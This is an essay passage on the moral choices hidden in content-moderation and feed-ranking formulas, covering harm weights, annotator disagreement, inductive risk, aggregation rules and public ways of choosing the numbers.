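Britain's Online Safety Act comes closer to letting users set their own limits. Its user empowerment duties require services that the regulator, Ofcom, places in "Category 1" to give adults tools that either reduce their chance of encountering certain legal material or warn them about it. The material includes content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and abuse based on characteristics such as race or religion. The services must also offer every registered adult an early opportunity to keep or change the default for each tool. The Act doesn't give children this choice. Services that children are likely to use must be designed to prevent them from encountering content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

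In the United States, the rules on feeds for minors come mainly from the states. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both enacted in 2024, prohibit platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. The laws define these as feeds that rank or recommend posts using data about the user. New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. California's law already covers users a company knows are minors, and its age-checking requirement is due to start on January 1, 2027. The Meta settlement offers families the same two feeds as these laws, but it makes the algorithmic feed the default for teenagers, while the state laws make it opt-in.

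## The value judgements inside the formulas

A company, user or court that sets the numbers in a feed's ranking formula makes moral choices that can look purely technical. Suppose a platform has room for one of two videos, a diary of a long fast or a gardening lesson. The diary has a 30% chance of a click and, averaged over viewers, a 4% chance of worsening an eating disorder. The lesson has a 20% chance of a click and does no harm. If λ, the weight on harm, is 2, the diary scores 0.30 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.22 and the lesson scores 0.20, so the platform shows the diary. Each row of the table changes only one decision.

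| Decision | The diary appears if | The lesson appears if |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | only worse eating disorders count (4%) | feeling worse about one's body also counts (8%) |
| What stands for value | V is the chance of a click | V is the chance of being glad afterwards (diary 10%, lesson 15%) |
| Penalty weight | λ is 2 | λ is 3 |
| Baseline | harm is measured against an ordinary feed (4%) | it is measured against a feed with advice on recovery (6%) |
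| Removal threshold, if the diary has a 30% chance of breaking a rule | both errors are equally bad (threshold 0.5) | a miss is four times as bad (threshold 0.2) |
| Adding up | all viewers count through the average | the 5% of viewers who bear all the harm come first |

Reasonable people could defend either option in every row. The two scores are close by design, and with a bigger gap some of the choices would not affect which item wins. If the diary had a 60% chance of a click, it would still win if the team changed the definition of harm, λ or the baseline, but it would lose if the team changed the measure of value, the threshold or the aggregation method. A team that argues only about λ may therefore be arguing about a number that doesn't change the result.

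### What counts as harm, and who says so

A classifier learns what is harmful from examples people have labelled, so the labelling instructions contain a moral rule. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, separate three such rules that benchmarks often mix together. Text can be unsafe because of its language, because its author means harm, or because it gives usable instructions for doing harm. A request to a chatbot for a way to kill someone and get away with it is unsafe by the rule about intent, but safe by the rule about instructions because it gives none.

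Changing the written rule may not change what the software does. Zhang and colleagues gave four language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one rule at a time. When the rules about intent and instructions required different verdicts on the same text, the models got both verdicts right at most 53% of the time on any of four datasets, and as little as 6% on one. Newer models may do better. The answers counted as correct came from another model's ratings, but on a sample of 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with them 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the rule.

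People given the same instructions still disagree about what counts as hate speech. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three annotators considered the post bad, but only some considered it hateful. On a platform that bans hate speech but allows offensive posts, they would disagree about whether to remove these posts.

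Carelessness doesn't explain most of these splits. The annotators also highlighted the words that decided their label. In 58% of the pairs who split between "hate" and "offensive", more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to tell whether a particular split reflects culture, personal interpretation or one person's misreading.

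Engineers usually settle such splits by majority vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that this typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Platforms could instead ask the people a slur targets, but those people may also disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not generalise, but they are low enough to make it doubtful that a community has a single answer a platform could use.

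Another proposal keeps the majority's views and adds minority views to them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes models that extract the rules each demographic group seems to follow. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some items the majority had called safe, and engineers could add those rules to the majority's. Because the added rules can only make an item count as more unsafe, they protect a group that finds the majority too tolerant but don't help people who have reclaimed a slur and find the majority too strict.

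### Rudner, Jeffrey and Douglas

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid value judgements by sticking to the facts. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Because the seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science.

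Rudner anticipated the objection that a scientist could report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to accept it. He answered that reporting a probability of 0.9 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, which raises the same problem.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) defended that reply by considering how people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child, and a vet may want to give it to a monkey. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe serves one of them badly. Using the strictest standard for everyone would be wrong for those with less at stake. If the scientist reports only a probability, the doctor and the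 vet can each decide based on what is at stake for them.

Jeffrey responded to Rudner's regress by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. This nearly restates his position, and he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for it. He also conceded that textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to each.

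In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas moves the argument to an earlier stage of research. She argues that value judgements shape the data before anyone calculates a probability or has a hypothesis to accept. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats different doses of dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many showed cancer. Pathologists who classify doubtful tissue as cancerous risk overstating dioxin's danger, which leads to needless regulation, while those who classify it as healthy risk understating the danger. Maine weakened its water standards after an industry-sponsored re-reading of the slides.

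Douglas thinks values should help decide only how much evidence a claim needs and which errors to guard against. They may not replace evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Many philosophers have moved in this direction, and according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), the ideal of value-free science appears to have lost ground since 2000. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by broadening his assumption about the form their advice must take. A moderation model that gives reviewers only a "low", "medium" or "high" rating of a post's risk raises the same issue, because somebody had to decide where "high" begins.

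### A classifier that only reports a probability

Moderation systems often divide the work as Jeffrey proposed, with a model that estimates probabilities and a policy team that sets the threshold. A children's video app and an archive of war footage could then use the same model. The app might hide anything with more than a 5% chance of containing graphic violence, while the archive might hide only what is above 95%. If the model returned only a yes or no, the threshold built into it would suit at most one of them.

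A classifier's probability that a post is hateful is an estimate of what its raters would have said. Suppose raters from community A give a post with a reclaimed slur a 0.7 chance of being hateful and a post with a coded insult 0.4, while raters from community B give them 0.2 and 0.8. A model can be perfectly calibrated to either group. If community A were stricter about everything, the policy team could compensate by raising the threshold for removal. But the groups rank the posts differently, so no threshold on A's scores will remove the coded insult and keep the reclaimed slur. The people who chose the raters therefore made a decision that the policy team can't reverse by changing the threshold.

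Values can also enter during training. Engineers train a classifier by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are, and they can make some errors count more than others. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that modellers have to make social value judgements when they decide how much each kind of error counts, so that these judgements are part of building the model as well as using it.

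A later experiment suggests that engineers can often postpone this choice until after training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained models to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming that missing a case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They built this weighting into the training of some models. They trained others with an ordinary loss and applied the weighting to their predictions afterwards. The models trained without the weighting did better in every run, even when judged by the 99-to-1 standard. A second task, sorting everyday images, gave the same result.

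Autor and colleagues explain that a model has to learn how likely each case is as well as how to act on it. A heavy weighting pushes nearly all predictions towards "pneumonia", so the model gains less from learning to tell a 20% case from a 60% one. The weighting also distorts the number that comes out. If a model minimises its weighted loss perfectly, it reports

99p / (99p + 1 − p)

for a case whose true probability is p, which turns 1% into 50%. A policy team that took this output for a probability and then applied the threshold for a 99-to-1 ratio, 0.01, would count the cost of a miss twice. It would remove posts with a true probability of only about one in 10,000.

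These results favour Jeffrey's division of labour as engineering practice, at least for images. But an unweighted loss still isn't neutral, because a model that can't learn everything will make some errors, and the choice of loss affects which ones. Some philosophers argue that because several models can fit the same data, the choice between them must rest on social values. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks some of these arguments are too quick, because engineers also have reasons to do with accuracy for choosing a model, but agrees that putting those reasons into practice brings in other values.

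Rudner's regress also arises in practice. In Yadav's test of toxicity models, the best-calibrated one was off by 0.05 on average. That is accurate enough for a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.02, like the one calculated earlier for death threats, an error of 0.05 can make a harmless post look dangerous or hide a real threat. As Rudner said, whether engineers should accept the model's probabilities depends on how they will be used. Separating the job of estimating probabilities from the job of choosing the threshold makes the threshold visible as a value judgement, but the people who build the model still choose the labels and decide how accurate it must be.

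### Adding up gains and losses

Most of the formulas so far score a post for one viewer at a time. To judge a whole policy, a platform has to combine the results for everybody, and the usual method is to add them:

total = Σ (Vᵢ − λHᵢ),

where Vᵢ and Hᵢ are the value and harm for person i. Using a single λ assumes that a unit of harm means the same for everyone. If H comes from a survey about feeling upset, a person who ticks "very upset" easily counts for more than a stoic who suffers just as much.

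Adding up benefits and harms also lets small benefits to many people outweigh a grave harm to a few, as in the earlier example of a life sacrificed for trivial pleasures. This sometimes seems right, since few people would take down a popular recipe because one viewer in 100,000 will burn a finger. The objection is to treating a severe injury as equivalent to many burnt fingers.

A platform's formula can also give some people more influence than others, depending on what it adds up. Milano and colleagues describe how Spotify pools its subscriptions and divides the money among artists by their share of all streams. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10, and one plays a star 900 times while the other plays a folk band 100 times. Ignoring the company's cut, the band gets $2. If each person's fee went to the artists that person played, the band would get $10. Both rules apply equal weights, the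 first to streams and the second to subscribers. A feed that maximises total clicks works like the first rule, so one person who clicks 300 times a day counts as much as a hundred people who click three times each.

Milano and colleagues add that a platform has to compare people whose interests it measures in different ways, such as viewers, artists and society at large. They don't think a company can avoid this comparison by considering only the viewer's interests. An online shop that quietly boosts slow-selling products, for example, has already weighed its own interest against the customer's, without stating how.

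One alternative to adding is to give priority to the worst off. Let wᵢ be how well off person i is under a given feed, after subtracting harm. The strictest version, which resembles John Rawls's principle for social institutions, looks only at the person who does worst:

maximise the smallest wᵢ.

A milder version adds everyone up but counts a gain for more when it goes to somebody who has less, for example by adding logarithms:

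maximise Σ log wᵢ.

The table compares three hypothetical feeds for 100 users, one of whom is vulnerable.

| Feed | Each of 99 users | Vulnerable user | Total | Sum of logarithms | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 100 | 10 | 9,910 | 458.2 | 10 |
| Moderate | 99 | 60 | 9,861 | 459.0 | 60 |
| Strict | 70 | 70 | 7,000 | 424.8 | 70 |

Adding up everyone's units favours the permissive feed, adding up their logarithms favours the moderate one, and judging each feed by its worst-off person favours the strict one. Compared with the moderate feed, the strict feed gives one person 10 more units and each of the other 99 people 29 fewer, which is hard to justify. Using logarithms avoids this, but somebody has to make a further moral judgement about how much extra the worse off should count. With square roots instead of logarithms, the permissive feed narrowly wins.

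The other alternative is to treat rights as limits on what the platform may do. The philosopher Robert Nozick called these "side constraints", to distinguish them from goals. The objective becomes

maximise Σ wᵢ, using only actions that have at most a probability ε of violating any person's rights.

A side constraint and a penalty lead to different decisions when violating one person's rights would prevent more violations by others. Suppose a woman posts a lawful criticism of a religious leader, and the platform expects 20 people to receive threats from the leader's followers if the post stays up. Under a penalty on the number of rights violated, the platform would remove the post, since one wrongful removal is fewer than 20 threats. A side constraint forbids the removal because the platform itself would be wronging the woman, so the platform would have to deal with the people making threats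 instead. Many people would find that right for 20 threats but much harder to accept for 20 murders.

Constraints can also conflict. Stray and colleagues note that free expression is in tension with safety, because some people feel threatened if everyone may say anything. If a platform counts both being silenced and being exposed to threats as violations, every available action on some posts may break a constraint. The software then has no permitted action until someone ranks the rights or raises ε.

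### Values without a common scale

Some philosophers think certain values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure, so no λ could be correct. Someone comparing a feed full of fierce political argument with one that is dull but free of harassment might judge neither better. If the two were exactly equal in value, adding one good post to the dull feed should make it better than the fierce one. Most people would still be unable to say which was better, which suggests that the feeds were never equal and that the values are incommensurable.

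Engineers usually answer that the platform has to show people something, and that any consistent policy implies an exchange rate between the values, even if nobody admits it. The strongest evidence for this answer is that a platform that refuses to compare the values can make people worse off without preventing any injuries. Suppose a company allows a dance challenge that brings a million hours of enjoyment for each injury, but bans a skating challenge that would bring ten million. If it allowed the skating and banned the dance instead, people could have nine million more hours of enjoyment for every injury, with no extra injuries.

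But the company might have a good reason. Dancers may hurt only themselves, while skaters run into passers-by. If so, the two injuries are morally different and the policy is consistent. Comparing the rates is useful because the company then has to give that reason.

As a general claim, the engineers' answer is too strong. A choice usually narrows the rate only to a range. In the earlier example of three posts, choosing C over A and B fits any λ between 3 and 3.75. Some consistent policies have no single rate. When C was worth only 0.70, no λ selected it, but a limit of 5% harm per post did. That limit makes sense to someone who thinks risks above 5% are much worse than risks below it. Giving safety strict priority is also consistent, but no finite rate describes it.

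A rate can also be implied without being justified. A judge who sentences a burglar to two years and a forger to three implies that the forgery was 50% worse, but the judge may not believe this, and it may not be true.

A platform can therefore still use formulas when values are incommensurable, but it has a reason to use a range of λ instead of one value. If a team can agree only that λ lies between 3.1 and 3.7, that is enough to show C. If the team can agree only on a range of 2 to 5, each of the three posts ranks first for some value in the range, and the platform could let the user choose.

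### Whether formulas clarify or conceal

Supporters of formulas argue that people make moral choices with or without a formula, and that writing those choices as numbers at least lets others check them. Rudner warned against making such decisions "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". Douglas expects that once scientists state their values, it will be easier to see where they disagree and why. X's case supports this to a degree, because once it published its weights, outsiders could ask why muting an author counts for more than blocking one.

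Critics reply that a number can make a contested choice look settled. Muhumuza and colleagues found this effect in the classifiers themselves. A model trained on majority labels matched the majority on about 80% of the posts annotators agreed on and 58% of those they disputed. On posts where annotators split between hate and offence, its average confidence was 71% even when it was wrong. The average was 50% for a model that learned each annotator's habits separately, although that model matched the majority less often.

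Low agreement with the majority on disputed posts is not clearly a fault, since three other annotators might have produced a different majority. The false confidence hides the dispute from reviewers, which is a fault whichever side was right.

Formulas also favour whatever is easy to measure. A harm with no term in the score has a weight of zero, and because that weight is never written down, nobody has to defend it. Khosrowi and Beck's doubts about treating clicks as welfare apply here too, since a precise λ can't correct a V that measures the wrong thing. Yee, in *Machine Learning, Misinformation, and Citizen Science*, argues that misinformation labels depend so heavily on values that models that use them should face more democratic tests than researchers have recognised.

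Both sides are right about different parts of the system. Formulas make λ and the threshold easy to inspect, but the labels, the choice of raters and the missing terms stay hidden unless the company publishes them too. An auditor who receives only the weights can check the arithmetic but not what the numbers refer to.

### Choosing the numbers in public

Several methods try to make the less visible choices explicit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a moderator decide whose judgement a classifier should follow. The software learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The moderator then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women split evenly among four ethnic groups. The software repeatedly draws annotators who match that description, predicts their ratings and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would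 reverse a decision, which shows the moderator whether the decision depends on the jury's makeup.

Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found among the people who labelled a large toxicity dataset. Changing only whose opinions counted altered 14% of the classifications, which would mean 140,000 different decisions a day on a platform that classified a million comments daily.

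Gordon and colleagues model individuals instead of groups, which partly addresses disagreement within communities. But the jurors' verdicts are only predicted, without any discussion among the jurors. The moderator also picks the jury, and can choose one that will give the answer they want.

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes citizens' panels, in which real people deliberate. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery so that the panel reflects the wider public. In Oregon, small panels have repeatedly studied a ballot measure, questioned experts and advocates, and written a statement for other voters. A platform could ask such a panel how many wrongful removals it would accept to prevent one missed threat. Members would not need to know anything about software to answer.

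Public budgeting already has something close to a public vote on λ. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), participants vote on how an algorithm should divide money between projects that individuals favour and projects that serve shared values. They also vote on how much each value should count. When participants gave "curiosity and interest" 19% of the points, that value got 19% of the shared budget. They could then see which projects each part of the budget funded. Money is easier to divide than attention, because a funded project doesn't hurt anyone in the way a harmful post can.

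For news, *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes asking a representative sample of the public to score stories for their civic value and using the scores in the ranking. This would measure V by something other than clicks. The paper acknowledges the usual weaknesses of surveys, including people's wish to give respectable answers.

Experts can also draw up the list of values. Stray and colleagues began with published lists and held a workshop for about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society, nearly all of them based in the United States. Their list includes more than 30 values, from privacy to awe. They did not weight the values, and they describe public processes for settling trade-offs between them as an open problem.

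Any public process needs a rule for combining its members' preferred values of λ. Suppose five panel members want λ to be 1, 2, 3, 6 and 20. The average is 6.4 and the median is 3. If the member who wants 20 says 200 instead, the average jumps to 42.4 and the median stays at 3, so the median gives people less reason to exaggerate. But the median also ignores how strongly that member feels, even if they are the only one who has received a death threat.

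Software that helps large groups deliberate raises the same issue. It often picks a few opinions to represent thousands, and *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that participants usually can't see how it chooses them. The paper reports that, on data from real consultations, rules that guarantee sizeable minorities a proportional share of the selected opinions made the selection much more representative and still covered the range of views reasonably well.

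Proportional representation doesn't help very small groups much. If a kind of post attacks a minority that makes up 2% of users, a representative panel of 50 will include about one member of that minority. Organisers could reserve more seats for people at risk, as Gordon and colleagues' moderators did with their juries, but they would first have to decide who is at risk and how many seats they should get.
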